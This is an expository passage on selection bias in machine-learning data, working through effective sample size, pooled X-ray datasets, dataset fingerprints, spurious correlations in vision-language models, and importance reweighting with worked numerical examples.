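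Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, defended the Facebook survey, which they helped to run. Their team had designed it to detect trends and compare places, not to measure a national average. They calculated that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as the survey did in late March 2021. They also warned against treating ρ as a pure measure of selection. If an intimidating interviewer makes everyone in a perfectly random sample claim to be vaccinated, the error is large, and so is the ρ calculated from it. Even without false answers, ρ can rise as vaccination spreads, although nobody's chance of responding has changed. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge both points, but because ρ also depends on how people answer, differences in question wording may account for part of the gap between the surveys.

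The results of Yang and colleagues partly support the defence. The Facebook survey had a median effective sample size of 10,113 for the weekly change in American vaccination, compared with 15 for the overall rate. Subtracting one week's estimate from the next removes any bias they share. Bradley and colleagues object that the survey also overstated how fast vaccination rose. Both can be right, since the typical error in the weekly change was only 0.7 percentage points, but an excess of that size every week would add up to about 10 points in 14 weeks.

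### The same calculation for a model's loss

G can be any quantity that has an average, including a model's loss on each example. For the rule that labels a photograph by its background, the loss is 0 on an aligned photograph and 1 on a misaligned one. Half of the photographs in the population are misaligned, so the rule's true error is 0.5, and σ is also 0.5.

With the earlier selection probabilities of 0.9 for aligned photographs and 0.1 for misaligned ones, f is 0.5. A photograph is both selected and misaligned with probability 0.05, so the covariance of S with the loss is 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.2. Dividing by the two standard deviations, which are both 0.5, gives ρ = −0.8. The identity then gives

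error in the sample − error in the population = −0.8 × √(0.5/0.5) × 0.5 = −0.4

which is the difference between 0.1 and 0.5. The next table repeats the calculation for less diligent collectors with the same preference, starting from a population of 10 million photographs.

| Chance of keeping an aligned / misaligned photograph | Photographs collected | f | ρ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.009 / 0.001 | 50,000 | 0.005 | −0.057 | −0.4 |
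| 0.09 / 0.01 | 500,000 | 0.05 | −0.18 | −0.4 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 5,000,000 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 |

The gap equals Cov(S, loss)/f. Making every photograph ten times as likely to enter the data multiplies both the covariance and f by ten, so the gap stays the same. The quantity factor √((1 − f)/f) falls as the dataset grows, but ρ grows by exactly enough to offset this. In all three rows the effective sample size is about 1.6, so an estimate of the rule's error from five million selected photographs is about as accurate as one from one or two random photographs.

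The same reasoning casts doubt on Chooi's estimate that a survey would need about 130,000 responses from Pennsylvania to be as accurate as 1,000 random ones. Chooi holds ρ fixed while f rises. If the additional respondents were as unrepresentative as the first 2,503, ρ would rise too, and the effective sample size would stay near 18.

When two estimates share a bias, comparing them cancels it, which is why weekly changes in vaccination were more accurate than the weekly rates. Two models scored on the same biased test set may not share the bias. The rule based on blurry shapes is wrong equally often whether or not the collector kept a photograph, so its ρ is zero and its test score is right. The background rule's score is too high, so it wrongly ranks above the shape rule, 90% to 80%.

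A larger test set makes the developer more likely to choose the wrong rule. With 25 selected photographs, the shape rule, which is the one that works, gets the higher score by luck about 11% of the time. With 100 photographs this happens about 2% of the time, and with 1,000 almost never.

Measuring the gap requires information about the population. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, describe a sepsis model whose developer trained it on data from three American healthcare systems. Hospitals across the country then used it, and critics later found that it generalised poorly. The paper's method is meant to let developers foresee such failures without collecting records from the whole country. It assumes that individual-level national data are available for some causes of selection, such as income and education, but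 only averages and variances for others, such as disability. It reweights the model's losses to match the population on the first kind and assumes the worst case for the second, which gives an upper limit on the loss in the population.

That limit holds only if the method has identified every variable that drives selection and every kind of patient has some chance of appearing in the data. More records from the same three healthcare systems would make the estimates of the formula's terms more precise, but would not supply the missing facts about people outside those systems.

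### Limits of the argument

A sample that covers nearly the whole population has little room for selection error. In the population of 10 million photographs, a collector who has taken all 5 million aligned ones can add only misaligned ones. When the collection covers 90% of the population, the background rule's error in it rises to 44%, and at 99% it is 49.5%, close to the true 50%. Meng used the identity to compare a list covering 80% of a population with a survey that invites 1% and gets responses from 60% of them. The list gives the better average unless its ρ is more than about 26 times the survey's. Government records can reach such coverage, but a training set rarely can, because the model will also be used on photographs that nobody has taken yet.

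The identity also requires the sample to be part of the population in question. Zech and colleagues trained on X-rays from two sources outside Indiana, so no way of selecting Indiana patients could have produced their training data. A wider population could include all three sources, but the identity would then give the error relative to that population, not to Indiana. An infinite population is less of a problem, because the form Cov(S, loss)/P(S = 1) still applies.

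The most important restriction for machine learning is that the identity describes a fixed predictor, while training on more data can produce a different one. In the first regime, where the shape cue is noisy, the learner will still arrive at the background rule. Changing the mix of data can change the outcome. In *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026), classifiers learned to read coloured digits from between 100 and 50,000 images. The larger the share of digits in their usual colour, the more the classifiers gained from rebalancing the data.

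In the second regime, the shape rule makes no mistakes, so its loss has a standard deviation of zero and its gap is zero under any selection rule. The learner only has to find the shape rule, and more data of the same kind may help. If 90% of the photographs are aligned, increasing the sample from 5,000 to 500,000 raises the number of misaligned photographs from 500 to 50,000. That should reduce the geometric skew, but the statistical skew would remain because the share of misaligned photographs is still 10%.

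## What larger and more varied datasets have changed

Taking more photographs on the same pastures doesn't change the mix of backgrounds, but adding photographs from other places does, and that change can weaken a spurious correlation, strengthen it or create a new one.

Suppose a developer starts with the 5,000 cow and camel photographs, 90% of them aligned, and finds a second source in which animal and background are independent. Half of the new photographs are aligned, so adding about 1,700 brings the aligned share just below 80%. The shape cue, which is right 80% of the time, is then more accurate than the background. If instead only 10% of the new photographs are aligned, adding 5,000 removes the correlation.

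Pooling datasets can also create a spurious correlation. Suppose that 90% of the photographs from one country contain cows and 90% contain grass, while in another country both figures are 10%. Within each country, the animal and the background are independent. In a pool with equal numbers from both, 82% of the photographs contain either both cows and grass or neither, and the odds ratio between the two is about 21. This correlation arises because the animal and the background both vary with the country.

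### Adding a second hospital

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, measured how often pooling chest X-ray datasets does harm. They used four public collections and nine labels: seven diseases, "any of these" and "no finding". For each label, they trained one network on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second one, then tested both on new X-rays from both sources. The four starting collections, three possible additions and nine labels gave 108 settings, and they repeated the training three times in each.

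Compton and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among four groups made up of the patients with and without the disease at each of two hospitals. The added data came from one of these hospitals, so pooling made the training data more like the test data, but worst-group accuracy still fell in 47 of the 108 settings, or 43%. When they cut the pooled data down to the size of the original collection, it fell in 51% of settings. Some of the benefit of adding a second hospital therefore came from having more X-rays.

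The disease rates differed widely between collections:

| | MIMIC | CheXpert | NIH | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 243,000 | 192,000 | 113,000 | 100,000 |
| Pneumonia | 6.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Enlarged heart | 17.1% | 12.4% | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| Fluid in the lungs | 11.8% | 26.0% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Settings in which adding this collection lowered worst-group accuracy | 33% | 37% | 59% | 44% |

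These differences make the hospital a predictor of the label. The odds that an X-ray has the pneumonia label are about 1 to 14 in MIMIC and 1 to 75 in NIH. To be right as often as possible, a network should predict pneumonia only if the signs in the X-ray outweigh those odds. For a network trained on MIMIC alone, the signs must be at least 14 times as likely in a patient with pneumonia as in one without. If NIH is added to the training data and the network can recognise the hospital, the threshold remains 14 times for MIMIC patients but becomes 75 times for NIH patients. The network then misses more of the sick patients at NIH than one trained on MIMIC alone.

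By the same reasoning, adding MIMIC to NIH should do less harm, because a network trained on NIH alone already needs 75 to 1 for everyone. The results are consistent with this. For most individual diseases, the lower the disease rate in the added collection relative to the original, the worse the effect on worst-group accuracy. Predictions from a regression on the ratio of the two rates and the disease had a correlation of 0.57 with the actual changes.

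If disease rates at both hospitals stay the same, a network that takes the hospital into account is right more often on average. But it misses more of the sick patients at the hospital that has fewer of them, and it can become less accurate than a network that ignores the hospital if the rates change or it is used at a third hospital.

The networks could recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Compton and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of the disease networks. These classifiers distinguished the collections almost perfectly, including collections the networks had not been trained on, but were only 70–80% accurate on the disease. Another network identified which of four collections an X-ray came from with 73% accuracy, using only a square of 8 by 8 pixels cut from the centre of the image.

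To see whether the disease networks used this information, Compton and colleagues divided the test patients into two groups. If hospital A has the higher disease rate, the rule "sick if from A, healthy if from B" is right about the sick patients at A and the healthy ones at B. They called these patients the shortcut group and everyone else the leftover group. In 37 of the 47 settings where pooling did harm, accuracy rose in the shortcut group and fell in the leftover group. The rise is more informative than the fall, which is partly built in because the 47 settings were those where the worst group got worse, and the worst group nearly always belonged to the leftover group.

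Another possible explanation doesn't fit the pattern well. Adding a collection with little disease could make a network less likely to predict disease at any hospital, which would lower worst-group accuracy even if the network didn't use the hospital as a cue. But it would also raise accuracy for the healthy patients at hospital A, who are in the leftover group.

Diseases also differed in ways that the rates cannot explain. Adding a hospital improved worst-group accuracy for an enlarged heart almost every time but often lowered it for pneumonia, although both conditions had very uneven rates. Pneumonia was harder to detect, with a median worst-group accuracy of 0.16, compared with 0.36 for an enlarged heart. Compton and colleagues suggest that relying on the hospital improves a network's predictions more when the medical signal is weak. This fits the first regime, in which a noisy stable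 feature leaves uncertainty that the spurious one can reduce. They also note that the same disease may have been labelled differently across the collections.

### Why equal disease rates did not always help

An obvious remedy is to equalize the hospitals' disease rates, which Compton and colleagues did by discarding healthy X-rays from the hospital with the lower rate. In the 47 settings where pooling had hurt, the balanced pool gave better results than the unbalanced one in 45, but it also beat the single hospital's data in only 33. In the 61 settings where pooling had helped, balancing worsened results in 26.

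Lost data explains part of this. Balancing lowered worst-group accuracy in 27% of all settings, but in only 16% when both pools were the same size.

Balancing also removes the correlation between hospital and disease only in the pool as a whole, not necessarily among X-rays that look alike. Suppose that two hospitals have equal numbers of patients, half the patients at each are sick, and 90% of the sick patients at each have a grey patch on their X-rays. The patch also appears in 10% of healthy patients at hospital A and, because of an older scanner, in 50% of healthy patients at hospital B. Among X-rays with a patch, half of those from sick patients come from A, but only a sixth of those from healthy patients do. Disease and hospital both affect whether an X-ray has a patch, so looking only at X-rays with one makes the two correlated again, as selection did with the diseases of Berkson's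 patients.

The network can correct for the scanner's effects if the rest of the image identifies the hospital with certainty, but problems arise when it doesn't. Compton and colleagues point out that balancing failed most often for atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung), and that the hospital could be predicted from those networks' representations with 93% accuracy, compared with 99% for the others. This fits the theory, but it is weak evidence because it concerns only one of nine labels.

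### Which source to add

A hospital that runs out of its own records has to decide whose to borrow. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, describe the choice with a simple model. Let d₁ be the distance between the distribution of the hospital's own data and that of its future patients, and d₂ the corresponding distance for a borrowed source. If distances simply averaged, a training set with n₁ of its n examples from the hospital itself would be at a distance of

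(n₁/n) · d₁ + (1 − n₁/n) · d₂

With 1,500 examples at a distance of 0.1 and 4,500 borrowed ones at 0.5, the average distance is 0.4. By this measure, the training set is four times as large and four times as far from the patients it is for. For the family of distance measures that Shen and colleagues use, the average is an upper limit on the mixture's distance, and a mixture can be closer to the target than either of its parts. For example, mixing photographs that are 90% aligned with photographs that are 10% aligned produces a set closer to the target than either group alone.

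Shen and colleagues tested the idea on records from 12 American intensive-care units, using 1,500 patient stays from each to predict which patients would die. Adding one hospital's records raised the AUC at a second hospital by 0.08 and lowered it at a third by 0.01. To predict such results, they trained a classifier to distinguish two hospitals' records and used its average score as a measure of how different the hospitals were. The score had a correlation of −0.30 with the change in AUC when a model trained at one hospital was applied at the other. It was therefore a weak predictor, but differences in the patients' age, sex and race had no significant correlation with the change.

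At one hospital, a logistic regression trained on local records had an AUC of 0.842. Adding records from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, and adding records from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. The effect also depended on the model, since at another hospital even the least similar records slightly helped a recurrent neural network. At the first hospital, the similar records raised the overall AUC but lowered accuracy in the worst subgroup from 0.75 to 0.50. Shen and colleagues attribute this drop to small samples, but it is a reason to check subgroups before accepting new data.

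### Do web collections carry a signature?

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, tested whether collections of millions of web images also have fingerprints like those in hospital data. They revived a 2011 game called "Name That Dataset", using a million images from each of three collections: YFCC, which contains photographs from Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which contain captioned pictures from web pages. They then trained a network to identify which collection a new image came from.

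Liu and He trained a neural network to identify which of three image collections a picture came from. It was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A tiny network with 7,000 adjustable parameters managed 72.4%. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the labelled images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. Liu and He also ran a control in which they replaced the three collections with random samples from just one of them, YFCC. Networks could memorise small training sets drawn from these samples, but their accuracy on new images stayed at chance. The differences between the real collections must therefore come from how their makers gathered them.

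Liu and He thought that the networks had learned something about what the pictures show, partly because accuracy stayed high when they blurred the images or added noise. *What Are We Really Measuring?* describes several experiments that point instead to image resolution. Resizing a large photograph to the network's input size leaves different traces from resizing a small one. The networks classified meaningless computer-generated textures by their original size. They assigned about 75–83% of textures 100 pixels wide to DataComp, which has many small images, and about half of those 640 pixels wide to CC. Shrinking every photograph further and enlarging it again reduced accuracy from about 85% to about 70%.

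In another test, networks saw only the difference between each photograph and a resized copy, and identified the collection 88–89% of the time. This shows that traces of resizing carry a lot of information, but the networks may also have used content, because subtracting a coarser copy leaves the photograph's fine detail. Resolution is also a doubtful explanation of why more training images helped. A sample of 2,000 images from CC already has almost the same mix of resolutions as the whole collection, but in Liu and He's experiments accuracy kept rising, from about 72% with 10,000 images per collection to about 85% with a million.

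*What Are We Really Measuring?* then proposes a measure of content alone. A general-purpose vision model turns each image into a list of numbers, and a clustering program sorts the images into three groups without being given their source. The groups matched the collections 46.95% of the time. The paper calls this near chance, but it is well above the 33.3% expected by chance. Clustering also finds only the most prominent divisions among images, such as people as opposed to landscapes, so it can miss a subtler difference between collections that a trained network could easily use.

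In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) removed everything except the content of each image. They had one model describe the image in words and trained another to identify which dataset it came from using the description.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| A map of which object covers each pixel | 69.8% |
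| A long written description | 66.1% |
| A one-sentence description | 63.8% |
| New images generated from the short descriptions | 58.1% |
| The average colour of the image | 48.5% |

A written description of an image does not record its resolution. A small, blurred picture might lead to a vaguer description, but that seems unlikely to raise accuracy from 33% to 64%. The generated images are a further check because the same program made them all. Content and resizing traces can each identify a collection far more often than chance, so a network that has both can do without either one.

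The datasets differ in content because their images were collected and filtered differently. YFCC's images come from Flickr, where users upload holidays, landscapes and social events, so many show outdoor scenes with people. DataComp's filtering kept images that resembled those in ImageNet and that an existing model scored as matching their captions. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this is why DataComp's images contain the fewest different objects, often a single product on a plain background. The probability of selection (S = 1) therefore depended on what an image showed and how well its caption fitted.

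Whether a signature does harm depends on how people use the data. "Name That Dataset" doesn't tie any collection to a particular label, and selection on the input alone produces only covariate shift. But if a developer took cow pictures from YFCC and camel pictures from DataComp, the network could classify the animals by the traces of resizing, just as detectors of COVID-19 classified patients by the source of their X-rays. If most of the signature is an artefact, the collections cover the visual world more similarly than 84.7% suggests, but pooling them still exposes a model to a cue that people can't see and that a network with 7,000 parameters may be able to learn.

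### Where variety helps

Liu and He also found evidence in favour of pooling. They trained networks without labels on six collections, teaching them to recognise two altered versions of the same image, and measured the loss on each collection. The loss on each collection was lowest for the network trained on that collection. But the network trained on an equal mixture of all six, with no more images in total, had the lowest average loss, at 1.871, compared with 1.912 for the best network trained on a single collection.

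The best-known example of the benefits of web data is CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI. It learns to match images with their captions, and can then classify a photograph by comparing it with the written name of each category. For most models trained on ImageNet's labels, accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on other kinds of images, such as sketches of the same objects, follow the kind of line that Miller and colleagues found. CLIP models lie above that line, which means they are more accurate on the sketches than other models with the same accuracy on ImageNet.

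In *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues studied how much of this depends on the data. Fang and colleagues had earlier attributed it to the variety of CLIP's training images, not to their number, the captions or the training objective. Nguyen and colleagues extended that comparison to six web sources, training CLIP models on up to 15 million image-caption pairs in most experiments. They tested the models on four variations of ImageNet, including one of sketches, one of paintings and sculptures, and one of household objects in odd positions.

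No single source of training data gave the best results on every test. Models trained on images from the stock-photo agency Shutterstock did best on sketches, while those trained on images from the discussion site Reddit were the most robust on objects in odd positions. This is the expected pattern if robustness comes from training on similar images.

Nguyen and colleagues gained less than they had hoped from combining sources. Models trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, another web collection, fell on a line between those for the two sources alone. Training on all 30 million pairs made the models more accurate but left them on the same intermediate line, so the line depended on the mix of sources rather than the amount of data.

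This is compatible with Liu and He's finding that the mixture did better. A mixture is seldom the best training data for any one kind of picture, since some of its sources suit that kind less well, but it can be the best for many kinds at once because no single source suits them all. Developers therefore have reason to mix sources unless they know where the model will be used, in which case they have reason to choose data for that setting.

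Model size seems to help as well. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) searched CLIP models for components that contributed unexpectedly strongly to a classification, then used them to collect images that misled the model. They found over 220 failure cases. Some came from spurious correlations, and others from ambiguous words such as "crane" (a bird or a machine) or from words printed in the picture. The researchers added 50 spurious features that others had found in ImageNet, then measured how well CLIP models of several sizes distinguished true members of a category from the misleading images. Larger models were consistently better at this, though the failures did not disappear.

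The same experiments show how a robust model can lose its advantage. CLIP resisted spurious correlations better when it compared images with category names than when Dreyer and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top of its representations. They trained one such classifier to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, using a version of CLIP adapted to skin images. It treated a red tint as a sign that a mole was harmless. Adding red to the pictures lowered its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other moles from 68.1% to 82.8%. CLIP had learned many features from varied data in the first stage of training, but the narrower data of the second stage determined which of them the classifier used. Varying the redness signal during the second stage cut the drop in accuracy on melanomas from about 21 percentage points to about 5.

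### Polar bears on dirt

Results on CounterAnimal, a test set from 2024, are less favourable to CLIP. It contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal, divided into those with a typical background, such as polar bears on snow, and those with a less common one, such as polar bears on dirt. Models are consistently more accurate on the typical backgrounds. For a large CLIP model, the gap was 15 percentage points.

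In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the backgrounds cause the whole gap. They used a program that outlines objects to cut out the animal, placed it on plain grey and tested the same model on the resulting images. The gap shrank to 8.5 points, but it should have closed if the background were the only difference between the two sets. The background accounts for a little under half of the gap, and the photographs with uncommon backgrounds are apparently harder for other reasons too.

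The gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points with AlphaCLIP, a variant that accepts an outline as a hint about which region to focus on. This is weaker evidence about the photographs, because AlphaCLIP still receives the background and may still use it. Beery and colleagues had found the same problem with wildlife cameras, where new locations remained harder than familiar ones even after the scenery was cropped out. Uncommon backgrounds tend to come with other uncommon features, perhaps a different season, distance or pose, so comparing two sets of real photographs rarely isolates the effect of the background.

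### An umbrella in the sunshine

Newer models combine vision with a language model and answer questions about pictures. Nobody can list every correlation in the billions of images used to train them, so *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) started from a model's mistakes. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, got 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing tests wrong. It then flagged 1,717 of those mistakes as possibly caused by a spurious correlation, and human reviewers accepted 194.

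For each of these, an image generator made ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. For example, if a person holding an umbrella had led the model to answer "rainy" on a sunny day, the generator made ten sunny scenes with an umbrella and ten without. Yang and colleagues kept the question if at least one of three models was 30 or more percentage points less accurate on the pictures with the feature. The final test, SpuriVerse, has 124 types of correlation, each with one original photograph and ten generated images.

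| Model | Original photographs | Generated images | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models in the test scored below random guessing on the original photographs. Two open models scored 37.9%, slightly higher than Qwen-VL-Max, the best closed model.

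These low scores overstate the problem. The photographs were included in the test because GPT-4o had got them wrong, so its low score follows from the selection. The other models' scores are lower too, because models that learn from similar data make similar mistakes. The generated images are a fairer test, although Yang and colleagues also used the models' answers on them to decide which questions to keep. The best model was right about half the time on those images, compared with 82% on ordinary questions. The 194 accepted mistakes are less than 2% of all the mistakes GPT-4o made, but the search probably missed many others of this kind because it relied on GPT-4o to recognise its own errors.

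Warning the models about spurious features helped. When GPT-4o was prompted to describe possible spurious features first and then answer without relying on them, its accuracy on the original photographs rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about two points.

Fine-tuning helped more. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 70% of the correlation types and tested it on the rest. Training on the original photographs raised its accuracy from 35.2% to 45.6%. Training on the generated images, ten for each type, raised it to 78.4%. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to use the whole scene, even for correlation types it was not trained on. The test set contained only about 25 photographs, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a rise this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

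Another possible explanation is that the model learned to avoid the obvious answer, which was wrong in every training image. That rule would work on the held-out types, where the obvious answer is also wrong, but would reduce accuracy elsewhere. The model's overall performance did fall, by 14%. Yang and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that part of models' usual accuracy comes from shortcuts such as choosing the obvious answer, which is also plausible. A training set made entirely of misaligned examples has its own spurious correlation in the opposite direction. Mixing in ordinary questions would help distinguish the two explanations.

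The models in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026, which are much more capable in general. Finding out how much of the improvement extends to misleading umbrellas will require new measurements.

### ImageNet and texture

The full ImageNet collection has about 14 million images, but the training set in common use, from a 2012 competition, has 1.2 million. People who argue that size does not cure bias often cite the larger number when they say that networks trained on ImageNet still recognise objects by texture instead of shape.

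The claim about texture comes from a 2019 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues. They made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People mostly answered "cat", while standard networks trained on ImageNet mostly answered "elephant". When the researchers repainted the training photographs in random artistic styles, so that texture no longer predicted the category, the networks relied more on shape.

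In 2025 Burgert and colleagues re-examined this result. A network's choice between conflicting cues may not show how much it depends on each cue in a normal photograph, so they weakened shape, texture and colour separately and measured how much accuracy fell. By this measure, the networks relied mainly on local shape, meaning the form of small parts of an object, and were not especially dependent on texture. The two experiments are compatible, because a network can follow texture when it conflicts with the outline and still lose more accuracy when a photograph's small shapes are removed than when its texture is.

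Neither result makes ImageNet a good example of sampling bias, because a perfectly random sample of the world's elephants would link elephant skin to the label just as firmly. The species causes the texture, and the link breaks only in pictures that somebody has made to break it. Selection plays a smaller part. ImageNet consists mostly of photographs and has few drawings, so training on it does little to teach a network to recognize an elephant without its skin texture. Adding more photographs would not fix this lack of overlap.

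Yang and colleagues mention that butterflies in ImageNet often appear with flowers. Butterflies also rest on bark, gravel and walls, where they make less attractive photographs. A larger collection made from the same kind of search results would have the same bias towards flowers. A collection that included records from a field survey, in which observers photograph every butterfly they meet, might not.

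## Correcting for selection by reweighting

A developer who can't collect new photographs can try to correct for the sampling bias in the existing ones by giving under-represented ones more weight in training. This requires information about how the photographs were selected, because different populations can produce the same training data when sampled differently.

### What has to be known

In 90% of the 5,000 cow and camel photographs, the animal is on its usual background. The photographs came from a population in which animal and background were independent, but the collector kept aligned photographs with probability 0.9 and misaligned ones with probability 0.1. The same 5,000 photographs could also have come from a population in which 90% of the animals stand on their usual background, if the collector had kept a random half. When the shape cue is blurry, the shape rule works better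 in the first population and the background rule works better in the second. We can't tell from the photographs which population they came from, even if we had five million of them.

Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, proved when P(y | x) can be recovered from selected data, given a causal diagram that includes the selection variable S. They call P(y | x) recoverable if any two populations that fit the diagram and produce the same selected data must also have the same P(y | x). Without further information, this holds if and only if S is independent of Y given X in the diagram. Independence is sufficient because it means that P(y | x, S = 1) = P(y | x). To prove that it is also necessary, they showed that every diagram without it allows two populations that produce the same selected data but have different P(y | x). No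 estimator can converge to the true P(y | x) in both, however many selected examples it receives.

The blurry photographs fail the condition because the collector's choice depended on which animal was there, and the photograph leaves that uncertain. Sharp photographs meet it because the picture determines the label, so knowing the label adds no information about the chance of selection. This agrees with the earlier finding that selection changes the best predictor only in the first regime.

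When the condition fails, data from outside the sample may help. Suppose there is a further variable C, recorded in the training data, such that S is independent of Y given X and C together. If the distribution of C for each x in the population is also known, then

P(y | x) = Σ_c P(y | x, c, S = 1) · P(c | x)

The first factor comes from the selected data and the second from the outside source. For example, suppose tourists and farmers each took half of all the photographs on sand. Cows appear in 20% of the tourists' pictures and 80% of the farmers', so half of the sand pictures show cows. A collector who uses a travel website gets 90% of their sand pictures from tourists, and finds cows in only 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26% of them. The collector can recover the 50% if they know that the true split is half and half, and learning the split doesn't require labeling any photographs.

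Measuring every variable that directly influences selection is always enough, provided the inputs are also measured in the population. Sometimes a smaller or different set is enough. Deciding which set is enough requires a causal diagram, and Bareinboim and colleagues admit that this is a lot to ask of a scientist. They argue that any method of recovery relies on the causal knowledge in such a diagram, even if its users don't write it down. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) extends the approach to samples with both selection bias and confounding, and turns it into a practical regression method.

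### Weights that undo the selection

If the selection probabilities themselves are known, the correction is simple. By the selection formula, the training data contain each kind of example in proportion to its frequency in deployment times its chance of selection. Dividing by that chance undoes the distortion. The importance weight of an example is

w(x, y) = P_deploy(x, y) / P_train(x, y) = P(S = 1) / P(S = 1 | x, y)

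and the expected weighted loss on the training distribution is

Σ P_train(x, y) · w(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y) = Σ P_deploy(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y) = R_deploy(f)

where the sums run over all possible examples. Minimising the weighted average loss therefore aims at the deployment loss. P(S = 1) is the same for every example and doesn't affect which model is best, so weights of 1/P(S = 1 | x, y) will do.

In the cow and camel example, an aligned photograph gets a weight of 1/0.9, or 1.11, and a misaligned one gets 1/0.1, or 10.

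| | Photographs | Weight of each | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, shape cue right | 3,600 | 1.11 | 4,000 |
| Aligned, shape cue wrong | 900 | 1.11 | 1,000 |
| Misaligned, shape cue right | 400 | 10 | 4,000 |
| Misaligned, shape cue wrong | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |

The weighted totals add up to the 10,000 photographs the collector started with. The background rule is right on 50% of this total and the shape rule on 80%, as in the population, so a learner that minimises the weighted loss will choose the shape rule.

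The price is precision, since 500 photographs now carry half of the total weight. Kish's effective sample size measures the loss:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 10,000² / 55,556 = 1,800

The weighted sample is as informative as 1,800 random photographs, or 36% of the 5,000. Without weights, it was only as informative as one or two random photographs for estimating the background rule's error. The unweighted estimate of the shape rule's error was already right, so weighting only adds noise to it.

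With the right weights, more data from the same collector becomes useful again. The effective sample size stays at 36% of n as n grows, so ten times as many photographs are equivalent to a random sample ten times as large.

### When some examples are nearly or entirely missing

The 36% depends on how strongly the collector avoided misaligned photographs. In the next table, every case starts with 10,000 photographs, and the chance of selection stays at 0.9 for aligned photographs but decreases for misaligned ones.

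| Chance of keeping a misaligned photograph | Misaligned photographs in the data | Weight of each | Effective sample size | Share of n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 10 | 1,800 | 36% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 100 | 198 | 4.3% |
| 0.001 | 5 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.4% |
| 0 | 0 | undefined | 4,500 by the formula | 100% by the formula |

In the third row, five photographs stand for half of the population, and a wrong label on one of them would count as a thousand wrong labels. In the last row, overlap fails because the sample lacks half of the population. The remaining photographs all have the same weight, so the formula still gives the highest possible effective sample size. A high effective sample size is therefore not evidence of overlap.

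Developers often accept some bias in return for less extreme weights. Kimura and Hino describe two ways to do this. One raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. The other caps the weights by replacing the training distribution in the denominator with a mixture of the training and deployment distributions. In the cow example, taking the square root of the weights reduces their ratio from 9 to 3 and raises the effective sample size from 36% to 80% of n. The background rule's estimated accuracy is then 75%, far above its true 50% but still below the shape rule's 80%.

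The same weights can correct a test score. An ordinary held-out test estimates the loss on the training distribution, but weighting the loss on each held-out example gives a nearly unbiased estimate of the loss in deployment. Kimura and Hino also cite experiments in which the weighted estimates were consistently too low.

### Estimating the weights

Few data collectors know their selection probabilities. If selection depends only on the input, the weight simplifies to P(S = 1) / P(S = 1 | x), and Zadrozny showed in 2004 that it still restores the deployment loss. This weight doesn't involve the label, so a developer can estimate it by comparing the training inputs with unlabelled inputs from deployment. Hospitals, for instance, usually have many more X-rays than checked diagnoses.

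*Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) studied two estimators. The simpler one groups the inputs into clusters and estimates the chance of selection in each cluster as the fraction of its examples that have labels. If a cluster contains 1,000 examples in the full pool and 90 of them have labels, the estimate is 0.09.

The other estimator, kernel mean matching, skips the probabilities and looks directly for weights that make the training inputs resemble the deployment inputs. It minimises

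‖ (1/n) Σ wᵢ Φ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ Φ(x′ⱼ) ‖

where the xᵢ are the n training inputs, the x′ⱼ are m unlabelled deployment inputs, and Φ turns an input into a list of features. The weights have to lie between zero and a fixed ceiling, and their average has to be close to 1. If Φ recorded only whether a picture shows grass, the weights would match the proportion of grass and nothing else. Kernel mean matching uses a Φ so rich that two distributions with the same average Φ must be identical.

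An estimated weight can be wrong, and Cortes and colleagues calculated how much harm this can do. They compared a model trained with ideal weights to one trained with weights from counting. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two models' deployment losses differ by no more than

c · (B² / λ) · √( ln(2k/δ) / (p₀ · m) )

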